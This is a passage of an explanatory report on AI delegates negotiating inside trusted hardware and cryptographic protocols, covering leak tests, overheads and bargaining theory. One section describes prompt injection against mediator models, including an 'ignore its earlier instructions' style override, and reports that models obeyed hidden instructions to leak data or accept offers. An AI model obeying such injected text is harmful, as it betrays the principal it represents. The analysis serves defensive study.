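Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how models respond to such text. They asked ten models to act as an inventor's agent and reply to a buyer's request for full technical details. The prompt explained the NDAI design and told the agent to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. There were ten inventions and four conditions:

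- The prompt said that the agent was not in a TEE.
- The prompt said that it was.
- The prompt said that it was, and the agent had to call a tool to check the attestation. The check passed.
- The setup was the same, but the check failed.

Each combination ran five times, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each reply from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (every technical detail disclosed). These are the average scores for all ten models and for four of them.

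| | No TEE | TEE claimed | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |

An unsupported claim of a TEE alone raised disclosure by almost half. A successful check added very little on average, because seven models disclosed more than they had on the claim alone and three disclosed less. GPT-4o disclosed nothing in at least half of its runs after the check passed. A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models, and the average fell below its level when the prompt said there was no TEE.

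Bottazzi and Park began this work after a disappointing result with Diplomacy, a board game in which players win by making and breaking alliances. They had expected language models to form more alliances when they negotiated in a room that protected their secrets, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones and exchanged fewer messages.

The experiment with inventions used no TEE, and the result of the check was text that the researchers had written. They also scored only one reply to an opening request. A human negotiator who fully trusted the room might still hold something back at that stage, so a low score doesn't prove that a model misunderstood its situation. A more realistic test would be hard to run, because a real TEE would hide the replies from the researchers too.

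Still, a language model seems like the wrong component to decide whether a room is safe. Ordinary software on Ana's own computer can check the attestation before sending any private data, as it did when the delegates compared their scores. Her delegate would then reveal nothing if someone lied about the hardware. But this check wouldn't make an overcautious model share information, and a delegate that stays silent in a secure room doesn't benefit from the security.

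### One model in the middle

The two sides could also replace their separate agents with a single model that takes input from both. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using a model as the mediator that cryptographers normally try to do without. For Yao's two millionaires, the parties would agree on a model, a prompt to identify the larger number, and rules that each input must be a whole number of limited size and the answer must be either "first" or "second".

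That puzzle hardly needs a language model, but other questions do. Shumailov and colleagues describe research groups that want to know whether they are working on the same problem without revealing their unpublished ideas. Nobody can write an exact formula for when two projects overlap, but a model could read both groups' ideas and answer yes or no.

They set three conditions for such a mediator:

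- It keeps no memory of what it has read.
- Fixed rules, which the parties can verify, control what goes in and what comes out.
- The model is trustworthy and good enough at the task.

The last condition has no counterpart in cryptography. A secure computation has been proved to give the right answer, whereas a model's accuracy depends on how good it is at the question. When Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a map-colouring puzzle, it was right only 35% of the time, though it wrote correct code for the same check more often. Today's models are far more capable, but it still makes sense to use ordinary code for the parts of a problem that need an exact answer.

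*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) presents a working system of this kind, built on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. In one example, two parties each hold a secret list of suspicious bank accounts and want to know which types of fraud appear on both lists.

Their tests showed that the hardware alone was not enough, because a model could reveal the secret in its answer even when the TEE worked perfectly. They ran three small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used automated methods to write questions designed to trick each model into repeating what it was supposed to protect. Without further defences, the models leaked the secret in 49% to 100% of these attempts.

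Duddu and He added two defences. First, they trained each model not to reveal the secret even when an attacker directly altered its internal activity to extract it. Then they had a second model check every answer and rewrite any that still leaked information. Together, the defences reduced leaks to about 5% or less, including on requests to hint at a secret or spell it out. When an answer needed rewriting, the response time rose from two or three seconds to about 40.

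A 5% chance of a leak is low for one question, but the risk grows with each additional question. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. A mediator with no memory can't detect repeated questions, so the program around it has to count them.

Somebody also has to rent the machine and control the account. *Secure Agents* (Khambhati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to share that control. Its "agent" is a shared identity, not an AI, that the parties operate together through secure multiparty computation (MPC). It sends instructions to cloud services without any party seeing the secret details in them. Since MPC handles only the instructions, the main computation runs at normal speed. Ana and Ben could use such an identity to start the machine that hosts their delegates, so that neither had sole control of it.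 They would still rely on the cloud service to protect their data while processing it.

The research organisation Forethought imagines people using these mediators in everyday life. Its sketches of coordination technology include neutral systems that use confidential information to find complicated bargains "in minutes", tools that show a group where it agrees and disagrees, and a network that introduces people who ought to know each other. The same secrecy could also help companies fix prices.

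### Manipulated and mistaken mediators

A party can manipulate a mediator that reads free text through what it writes. Ben could write in his submission that Ana has already agreed to pay the whole $3,000, or tell the mediator to ignore its earlier instructions and favour him. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Liu tested 17 open-weight models acting as delegates by hiding instructions in the other side's messages that told them to reveal personal details or accept an offer. Depending on the model, they obeyed in 5% to 57% of the negotiations in which they received such a message. Liu tried better prompts and a guard written in code on one model, but neither did much to increase the share of negotiations that the model completed correctly and without breaching its duties.

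The sealed room makes some of these attacks less harmful. Ben's message might trick Ana's delegate into mentioning the house sale, but the room still erases the conversation if the talks fail. A message that instructs her delegate to accept a bad offer is just as dangerous inside the room, because the room releases any deal the delegates reach.

Verification also helps the attacker. To trust an attestation, both sides need to know exactly which model is running, which in practice means using a model with public weights. But Ben can download the same model and try thousands of phrasings on his own until he finds one that works. Shumailov and colleagues give this as a reason open models may not be the best choice, although they also say that running the mediator in a TEE restricts the parties to open models.

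The surest defence is to leave the model less to decide. Ana can set a maximum of $2,000 in ordinary code that no message can alter, just as the investor in the NDAI model sets a budget. If the mediator can output only "A", "B", "C" or "no deal", a successful trick can produce the wrong plan but can't reveal why Ana is in a hurry. The parties can also restrict the inputs to numbers, which are much harder to hide instructions in than paragraphs. But each restriction removes some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive. If the inputs are numbers and the output is one of four fixed answers, Ana and Ben could go back to MPC.

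Bad judgement is harder to guard against, because the mediator may be wrong even if no one has tampered with it. It might overrate inventions that are described confidently, or misunderstand what Ana meant by "soon". Separate delegates help because each side chooses its own and both must approve a deal, so one can still object to the other's mistake. A single mediator could also propose deals and leave each side's delegate to accept or refuse them.

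Deleting the conversation makes both problems worse. If Ana gets a poor deal, she can't read the transcript to find out whether Ben's delegate bargained well, her own misjudged the price, or a hidden instruction determined the outcome. The two sides could keep an encrypted copy that opens only if both consent, but Ben could refuse, and the copy would still contain the date of Ana's house sale.

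## What protected computation costs when the computation is an AI model

When Ana's and Ben's delegates chose a date for the fence, each scored the plans on its own computer, and only the scores went through a secure protocol. Running a whole delegate under protection takes far more computation, because a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it writes. The overhead depends heavily on the method. In measurements from 2026, a trusted execution environment (TEE) with well-tuned software slowed a large model by about 3%. A zero-knowledge proof took over a thousand times as long as the computation it covered, and a mixture of encryption and secure multiparty computation (MPC) slowed small models by a factor of about 30,000.

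These figures come from models of very different sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2, older models still used as standard tests, have just over 100 million parameters each, while the largest models now have more than a trillion. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass, or one run through the network, can read many tokens at once but normally writes only one.

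### Why matrix products are cheap and softmax is dear

An ordinary language model spends most of its time on matrix products, which multiply long lists of numbers by the model's weights and add up the results. Secret sharing suits this work because the parties can multiply their shares by public weights without exchanging messages. If the weights are secret, the parties need triples prepared in advance, but they can process a whole matrix at once and exchange all the messages in one round.

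Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply numbers while they stay encrypted, also handles matrix multiplication efficiently. It allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row, because each one adds noise to the encrypted result. The multiplications in a matrix product don't depend on one another, so the whole product uses little of that limit. Once the limit is reached, the computer must either refresh the encrypted numbers, which is slow, or switch to MPC.

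The difficulty lies in three steps that come between the matrices:

- *Softmax* turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. This takes exponentials and a division, and usually a search for the largest score.
- *GELU* is a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to 0.
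- *Normalisation* rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard spread, which means dividing by a square root.

An ordinary chip computes nonlinear functions such as GELU and normalisation quickly. Protocols that can only add and multiply have to approximate each function with polynomials, often a different one for each range of inputs, and use hidden comparisons to select the right polynomial. Each comparison is a series of small steps that must run in order. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, explain that GELU adds the most overhead in MPC because it requires so many messages. Under homomorphic encryption, normalisation adds the most because an inverse square root takes many multiplications in a row.

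### Small models under encryption

*EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work along these lines. A client holds private text and a server holds the model. The server computes the matrix products on encrypted numbers, and the two sides switch to MPC for softmax, GELU and normalisation. The times below are for one forward pass on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, including the calculated delay of a fast local network.

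| Model | Tokens read | Unprotected | Protected | Times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 64 | 4.2 milliseconds | 1.6 minutes | 23,000 |
| BERT-base | 128 | 4.5 milliseconds | 2.1 minutes | 28,000 |
| BERT-large | 128 | 9.1 milliseconds | 5.3 minutes | 35,000 |

Zhu and colleagues round this to 30,000. The slowdown is worse over longer distances. On a slow connection where a message and its reply take 80 milliseconds, BERT-base needed 8.9 minutes, about 120,000 times as long as without protection. The researchers also had to make the models easier to encrypt, so they retrained them for each task with simplified versions of the difficult steps. Accuracy on three language tests fell by 0.65 to 2.5 percentage points compared with standard BERT.

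Matrix products involve few sequential steps and few messages, but there are so many of them that they can still take up most of the time. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with a slower encryption library, matrix products took 173 of the 180 seconds that each layer needed. On the slowest network, the time for matrix products stayed the same, while the time for GELU rose from 3 seconds per layer to 30.

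*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) cut the time to run BERT-base to about a second by making stronger assumptions. It assumes that the model is public, that the two servers holding shares of the client's text don't collude, and that a trusted dealer gives them one-time keys in advance. These keys let each server compute its share of a comparison's result without further messages. On two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, one pass over 128 tokens took 1.15 seconds, or 3.4 seconds with the delay of a local network. SIGMA, a 2024 system with the same design, took 1.6 seconds on the same machines before network delay. The 3.4-second pass is about 750 times slower than the 4.5 milliseconds Zhu and colleagues measured for an unprotected pass, but the ratio is only rough because the hardware differs.

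Ana's and Ben's delegates could each run one of the two servers, since neither wants the other to learn its secrets. But the protocol assumes that both follow the instructions, and a dealer who passed one side's keys to the other would expose everything. Each run of BERT-base also uses up nearly 14 gigabytes of keys.

### Why the published figures are hard to compare

Das and colleagues examined 62 systems, published between 2022 and July 2026, for running language models and related models under MPC, homomorphic encryption or both. These form 1,891 possible pairs, of which 395 had compatible workloads. When the researchers also required matching security assumptions, similar changes to the model, the same way of counting resource use and enough published detail, only one pair was left. That pair qualified because one team had rebuilt the other's system.

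Researchers often compare BOLT and BumbleBee, two systems that run BERT-base between two parties with the same mixture of methods, but their published figures may not be comparable. BOLT's paper does not state whether its performance figures are for a single query or an average over several, and BumbleBee's gives the number of message rounds only for parts of the computation.

Reported times can depend heavily on averaging across queries. NEXUS, which uses only homomorphic encryption, takes 52 seconds per token on a model of about 8 billion parameters when 32 queries share the work, but about 28 minutes when it runs one query alone. The longer time applies to Ana and Ben, who have only one fence to discuss and no other users to share a batch with.

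Das and colleagues also projected how much each approach would slow down a 70-billion-parameter model, which produces a token in tens of milliseconds without protection.

| System and date | Protection | Published, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, 2024 | MPC between two parties with a dealer, on GPUs | 23 to 38 seconds | 2 minutes |
| PUMA, 2023 | MPC among three servers on a fast network | 164 seconds | 27 minutes |
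| BumbleBee, 2025 | Homomorphic encryption and MPC, on ordinary processors | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS, 2025 | Homomorphic encryption, one query, on four A100s | 28 minutes | 4 hours |

These times are for a single token, and a modern model may generate thousands before it gives an answer. A thousand tokens would take 32 hours at SIGMA's projected speed and 96 days at BumbleBee's. SIGMA's figure leaves out the preparation. At 70 billion parameters, each pass would use about 1.4 terabytes of new keys. Delivering them over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second network would take 20 minutes for one pass and two weeks for a thousand.

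### Proving what a model computed

With a zero-knowledge proof, the delegate runs its model at full speed, then spends extra time proving that the result is right. Ben's delegate might do this to show that his offer came from the model both sides approved.

Early systems were very slow. ZKML, a compiler published in 2024, took 67 minutes to prove one pass of GPT-2 on an ordinary processor. zkLLM, from the same year, took 15.8 seconds for the same task on an A100 GPU and produced a 126-kilobyte proof. For a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkLLM needed 986 seconds to commit to the weights and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. A general-purpose compiler from 2025 took about 2,646 seconds per token on a 7-billion-parameter model.

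Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that, at zkLLM's speed, the proofs for a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That seems too pessimistic. A model generates tokens one at a time, but it can process a finished answer in a single pass, so a prover could in principle cover the whole answer with one longer proof.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) gives each layer its own small proof and uses commitments to tie one layer's output to the next layer's input, so many machines can work on different layers at once. For a model with 12 layers, the proofs total about 83 kilobytes. Wang tested only small pieces on an ordinary processor and projects that proving a pass through the full GPT-2 would take 14 minutes, or two minutes with 12 GPUs. NanoZK offers smaller and more flexible proofs than older systems, but not faster ones. The paper's comparison with those systems is easy to misread because it puts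 NanoZK's time for one layer (68 seconds) next to zkLLM's time for the whole model (15.8 seconds).

Checking a NanoZK proof for GPT-2 would take about six minutes, or 30 seconds on 12 processor threads, while running GPT-2 takes a few thousandths of a second. Anyone allowed to see the weights and the input would do better to run the model again, so the proof is useful only when the weights or the input must stay secret. The prover has to see the full input, so a customer can't use this method to hide a question from a cloud company, but a delegate can use it to prove something about its own principal's data.

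*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the best times so far for larger models. On an A100, proving one pass over 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took under half a second. The proofs for the smaller models were 17 to 20 megabytes, far bigger than NanoZK's. Before proving anything, the owner must commit to the weights once per model, which took 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and would take about half an hour for the largest.

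Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately and added up the times, some of which they estimated from measurements at other sizes, so a complete proof might take longer. A model with 13 billion parameters needs about 13 trillion arithmetic operations to read 512 tokens, which should take an A100 around a tenth of a second. As a rough estimate based on their total, the proof takes about 1,300 times as long as the computation.

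The system certifies a model's score on public test questions. The owner commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the questions, and the owner proves the score. A developer who doesn't know the questions in advance can't train a model specifically to pass those questions. This could give Ana evidence that Ben's delegate did well on an honesty test. Because the questions are public, a proof about a real negotiation would need an extra layer to hide what Ben told his delegate.

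### Cheaper checks that prove less

A proof is slow because it covers every step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only a few steps. The model's owner runs it and commits to every intermediate number, called an activation. The checker picks one output number at random and asks to see the numbers that fed into it. If those numbers, combined with the committed weights, produce the output number, the checker picks one of the revealed numbers and repeats the process, following a path back through the network to the input.

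Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking activations scattered at random, but when someone had swapped the model, the discrepancies appeared mostly in the late layers, so a random check would often miss them. Checking activations along a path takes the prover milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion parameters, it caught every substitute whose behavior differed greatly from the original's. Attempts to forge a convincing set of activations also failed, but nobody has proved that all such attempts must fail. The check also reveals some of the activations and weights, so it is not zero-knowledge. A company that would rather not publish its model might accept that small leak, but the leak is riskier when a delegate's activations encode its principal's budget.

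Anchuri and colleagues describe another method, which works when two servers run the same model and at least one is honest. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the range of steps to find the first one where they disagree, then checks only that step. Searching a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. But both servers need the input, so this method can't settle a dispute about data that only one side may see.

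Karvonen and colleagues go further and run the model again. The second run can give a different output, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. In one experiment they cite, the same prompt, run 1,000 times on the same software, produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the researchers' method, DiFR, has the provider and the checker agree on the random numbers in advance. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly, and the checker measures how far off the others are. About 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly whether a provider had saved money by rounding the model's weights to 4 bits.

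The provider does no extra work, and the checker can process the finished text in one pass, which is faster than generating it. But the checker must have both the weights and the prompt. Ana's delegate could not show its prompt to Ben's, because the prompt contains the date of her house sale, but it might show the prompt to an auditor they both trust. The evidence is statistical and works best against cheating that affects every answer. Like random challenges, it could easily miss a delegate that cheats only once.

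### Trusted hardware at nearly full speed

TEEs avoid most of this overhead because the chip works on ordinary numbers. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models with protection on and off, using the same server with an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. This setup encrypts the links between the GPUs, whereas NVIDIA had disabled protection across several GPUs in the earlier one.

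| Workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Model with 72 billion parameters on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% at most loads |
| Model with 229 billion parameters on four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% |
| Model with 8 billion parameters on one GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% |
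| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Protection barely slows the arithmetic. The delays come from communication, including the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In one test, standard software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that would otherwise have taken 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Standard software may also make the GPU wait while each new token travels back to the processor, but a software patch fixed this.

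Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up. Encryption reduced its bandwidth by 10% to 18%, which matters more when the GPUs have to exchange results often. They exchange a lot while processing a prompt, so a delegate that reads a long contract and gives a one-word answer slows down more than one that writes a long reply.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a small measured slowdown, as does NVIDIA, which reports similar results. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the protected machine takes, or test whether the protection holds. The attacks on these chips suggest that a small slowdown is not the only drawback.

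### How long a decision would take

The table converts each method's overhead into a delay, which is easier to judge, for one second and one hour of a delegate's computation.

| Protection | Measured on | Times slower | One second becomes | One hour becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE with tuned software | 229 billion parameters, eight B200s (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) | 1.03 | 1.03 seconds | 62 minutes |
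| MPC with a dealer | 110 million parameters, two RTX PRO 6000s (Ma and colleagues, 2026) | About 750 | 12 minutes | A month |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion parameters, one A100 (Liang and colleagues, 2026) | About 1,300 | 22 minutes | Nearly two months |
| Homomorphic encryption with MPC | 110 to 340 million parameters, one A100 (Zhu and colleagues, 2026) | About 30,000 | Over 8 hours | 3.4 years |

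The rows describe different tasks, and going from a small model processing 128 tokens to a large one reasoning for an hour is a big extrapolation. But the rows differ so much that the errors hardly matter for planning.

Delays add up in a negotiation because each delegate has to wait for the other's reply. Suppose Ana's and Ben's delegates exchange 20 messages that each take ten seconds to generate without protection. In a TEE, the negotiation lasts about three and a half minutes. If the computation is 750 times slower, it takes nearly two days, which is tolerable for a negotiation about a fence. At 30,000 times slower, it takes ten weeks, which may be too long for the agreement to be useful.

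Proofs need not slow a negotiation as much as the table suggests, because the delegates can negotiate at normal speed and prove only the final offer. MPC and homomorphic encryption can't postpone the cryptographic work, because that work produces each answer.

### From comparing two numbers to running a delegate

The time and data that protected computation requires depend at least as much on what the delegates compute as on how they protect it. Suppose they only want to know whether Ben's limit is at least as high as Ana's price. In a garbled circuit, comparing two 32-bit numbers takes 32 AND gates. Modern versions handle some other kinds of gate with almost no extra work. If each gate's table has four rows of 16 bytes, the tables total about two kilobytes, less than a short email. The inputs require further messages, but the delegates would still spend most of their time waiting for the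 network.

Now suppose they must divide up jobs such as digging the post holes, painting and trimming the hedge, and have drawn up 1,024 possible packages. Each delegate scores every package on its own machine. The protocol adds the two scores for each package and finds the highest total in a knockout tournament. This takes roughly 110,000 AND gates and seven megabytes of tables, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can carry in under a second. The inputs add some more. By comparison, the negotiation among 17 agents, with its hidden search, took nearly three hours.

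One pass of BERT-base in EncFormer exchanged 2.2 gigabytes during the MPC steps alone, about a million times as much data as comparing two numbers requires. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Das and colleagues project that the systems that rely on MPC would exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token.

A model as small as BERT-base can answer narrow questions about text, although it can't negotiate. In one test, Zhu and colleagues' encrypted model had to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and it got 87% right. With the system built by Ma and colleagues, a model the size of BERT-base could compare two short confidential descriptions in a few seconds, for instance to check whether two research groups are working on the same problem. Questions that need careful judgement require a larger model, which at present has to run in a TEE.

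Most joint decisions don't require running the AI model inside a protected computation, since each delegate can score the options locally. But neither delegate can then check how the other arrived at its scores.

### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Some overhead is inherent in protection. A protected computation can't take shortcuts that depend on a secret, which especially slows modern models, since many of them save time by using only part of the network for each token. One of the systems that Das and colleagues examined runs a model with 16.4 billion parameters, of which about 2.8 billion are active at a time. A protocol for such a model has to run the idle parts too or do extra work to hide which ones it skipped. A prover must also do at least the computation it is proving, and when parties have to wait for each other's messages, the speed of light sets a minimum delay.

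Protected computation does not inherently require a 30,000-fold overhead. Theorists have designed protocols whose theoretical overhead stays constant or grows only slowly with the size of the computation, although most of them are impractical at realistic sizes. Das and colleagues argue that better protocols alone cannot overcome three limits: the huge one-time keys, the volume of data that parties must exchange, and homomorphic encryption's reliance on sharing work among many queries. The projections support this for existing protocols. But the volume of data depends on the protocol. Homomorphic encryption on its own already needs very little communication, although it requires more computing.

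Engineering has cut running times considerably. On a local network, BERT-base took 15.5 minutes with BOLT in 2024, 2.5 minutes with BLB in 2025 and 2.1 minutes with EncFormer in 2026. Each figure comes from the system's own paper, so better hardware may explain part of the gain. Das and colleagues found that new cryptography contributed to the reported progress in 49 of the 62 systems they studied, but always alongside simpler models, faster chips or a different way of counting. The time for GPT-2 proofs fell from over an hour to under 20 seconds, and tuned software has nearly eliminated the slowdown from TEEs.

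Model size has increased much less than speed. The largest ordinary model that anyone had run fully under MPC or homomorphic encryption had 340 million parameters in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, and the record was still 13 billion in July 2026. One group reached 70 billion, but encrypted only part of the computation. Over the same period, the models people use passed a trillion parameters and began to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Fully encrypted delegates are much faster than in 2022, but have fallen further behind the delegates they would have to bargain with.

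## Honest inputs and kept promises: what secrecy alone does not secure

When delegates score the options on their own machines, each decides what to enter. Ana's delegate scored the three starting dates 7, 5 and 1, Ben's scored them 1, 6 and 8, and the second date, plan B, won with 11 points. If Ben's delegate had entered 0, 0 and 10 instead, the third date would have won with 11 points.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
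|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's delegate, honest | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben's delegate, lying | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 11 |

The protocol adds these numbers correctly and picks plan C. Ben gets a plan really worth 8 to him instead of 6, while Ana's result falls from 5 to 1. The lie takes no skill, because plan C now has at least 10 points and neither rival plan can have more than 10, so C can at worst tie whatever Ana's delegate enters. Secure computation also makes the lie safer, since nobody else sees the zeros.

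Ana's delegate can misreport in the same way. If it enters 10, 0 and 0, plans A and C tie at 10, and plan B, the best for the pair, scores 0. Tossing a coin between A and C gives Ana 4 and Ben 4.5 on average, whereas honest reports would have given them 5 and 6.

Game theorists call a rule incentive compatible if no party gains by misreporting its private data while the others are honest. Adding up scores fails this test, but a payment can fix that if a point is worth the same fixed sum of money to each side. The rule charges each delegate for what the other side loses because of its scores. Without Ben's scores, Ana would have had plan A, worth 7 points to her. With his honest scores, they get plan B, worth 5 to her and 6 to him, so he pays 2 and keeps 4. If his delegate lies, they get a plan worth 1 to her and 8 to him, so he pays 6 and keeps only 2.

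Ana pays 2 points by the same reasoning. But Ben's payment can't go to Ana, because her delegate could then increase it by exaggerating how much she likes plan A. The money has to go to a third party, such as a charity.

### The price of honesty

The rule that splits the fence's surplus equally has the same weakness. If Ana's limit is $2,000 and Ben's is $1,400, Ben pays $1,200. If his delegate claims a limit of $1,200, he pays only $1,100. But if Ana's limit had been $1,700, the same lie would have stopped them from building a fence that would have benefited them both.

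Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rule avoids this problem. They considered a seller with one object and a buyer who might want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them and can only guess what it is worth to the other. A good rule should meet three conditions:

- Each side does best by reporting honestly.
- Each side, knowing its own valuation, expects no loss from taking part.
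- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.

If the two ranges of possible valuations overlap, no rule meets all three without money from outside.

The fence poses the same problem. Suppose each delegate thinks the other's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between $1,000 and $2,000. Neither side gains by lying if each pays the lowest limit it could have stated and still got the fence. Ana's $2,000 limit leaves $1,000 of the $3,000 price, so Ben pays $1,000. Ben's $1,400 limit leaves $1,600, so Ana pays $1,600. Neither payment depends on the payer's own report, so Ben's delegate can't lower his bill by understating his limit, but doing so could lose him the fence.

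But the two payments total $2,600 and the fence costs $3,000, so the shortfall is $400, which equals the entire surplus. Averaged over all possible pairs of limits, the shortfall is about $167. Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula shows that no rule that induces honest reports and always gets a worthwhile fence built can work with a smaller average subsidy.

Without a subsidy, the best the pair can do is to build only when the surplus is at least $250. The rule that shares the surplus equally achieves this when both delegates lie as much as is in their interest. Chatterjee and Samuelson had already found an equilibrium for this kind of bargaining, a pair of strategies that neither side can gain by abandoning alone. In the fence example, each delegate claims two-thirds of its true limit plus about $417. Ana's delegate claims $1,750 and Ben's claims $1,350, so they build, and Ana pays $1,700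 to Ben's $1,300. If Ana's true limit had been $1,800, her delegate would have claimed about $1,617. The claims would have added up to $2,967, and the fence would not have been built, although the two neighbours would together have paid up to $3,200.

On these assumptions, the pair misses 44% of the fences worth building but still gets 84% of the possible benefit, because the deals it loses are the ones that offer the least gain.

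### Why no protocol escapes

The theorem applies to any way of bargaining, including ones not yet invented, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, however much haggling and encryption it involves, a mediator could ask both sides for their true limits, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the result. If Ben's delegate could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if Ben's limit were different, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

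So every procedure gives the same results as some mediator to whom both sides tell the truth, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no such mediator meets all three conditions. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) copies a mediator, so it has the same limit.

The theorem has exceptions. It applies only when there is real doubt about whether a deal is worthwhile, a condition that Figueroa (2026) includes when restating it in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*. If everyone knew that Ana would pay at least $1,800 and Ben at least $1,200, they could fix that split without asking either for a valuation. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. A textbook chapter, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, adds that the result can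 fail when the two sides' private data are correlated or when they trade a quantity that can vary continuously. The theorem also assumes that the value of money to each party is constant, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* finds natural cases where efficient trade is possible without that assumption.

Another way out is to drop the condition that no party expects to lose by taking part. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already designed rules that produce honest reports and efficient outcomes without a subsidy, but some parties would do better not to take part. Ana's and Ben's delegates could agree to such a rule in advance if they had a way to act before learning their principals' limits.

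### Replacing the mediator when both sides are selfish

Cryptographers usually prove that a protocol protects an honest party from a malicious one. Two self-interested delegates fit neither description, since each follows the protocol or cheats depending on which benefits it more. In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin asked whether two such players could do without a mediator.

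Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either yields or dares. Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben yields | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| Ana yields | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| Ana dares | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

A mediator picks one of the three cells without a crash, each with equal probability, and tells each driver only their own move. A driver told to dare knows that the other will yield, and gets 5. A driver told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to yield or dare. Yielding and daring are then both worth 2.5 on average, so the driver has no reason to disobey. Each driver averages 3⅓, compared with 3 if a public coin toss decided who yields.

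Two players with unlimited computing power can't reproduce this by talking. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) notes that talk alone gives them only mixtures of the game's ordinary equilibria, such as the coin toss. *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (Wang, Rane and Ishwar, 2013) finds that players can toss a coin securely if they send messages at the same moment, but if they take turns, they can securely produce only moves that are independent of each other.

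Dodis and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the players have limited computing power. If secure two-party computation is possible, the players can talk first, then move, and get the same payoffs as they would with the mediator. Neither can gain more than a negligible amount by cheating. The protocol works because if one player leaves early, the other punishes them by choosing the move that holds their payoff down as far as possible, which in Chicken is to dare.

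The threat of punishment deters cheating only if the other side believes it. In Chicken the threat is believable because a driver who expects the other to dare will yield, and the punisher then gets 5. In other games, punishing also hurts the punisher, so a cheat may count on being forgiven. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, avoided such empty threats by using only equilibria as punishments, but they proved that this works only for certain mixtures of ordinary equilibria. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, showed that in some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats.

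In the games Dodis and colleagues studied, nobody has private data. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern allowed for private data and larger groups, and *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) summarises their findings. Let n be the number of players, k the largest number who might collude for gain, and t the number who might behave unpredictably, perhaps because their software is faulty. The last two columns give the smallest group that can replace its mediator.

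| What the players have | Condition | Each selfish, none faulty (k = 1, t = 0) | Each selfish, one faulty (k = 1, t = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 |
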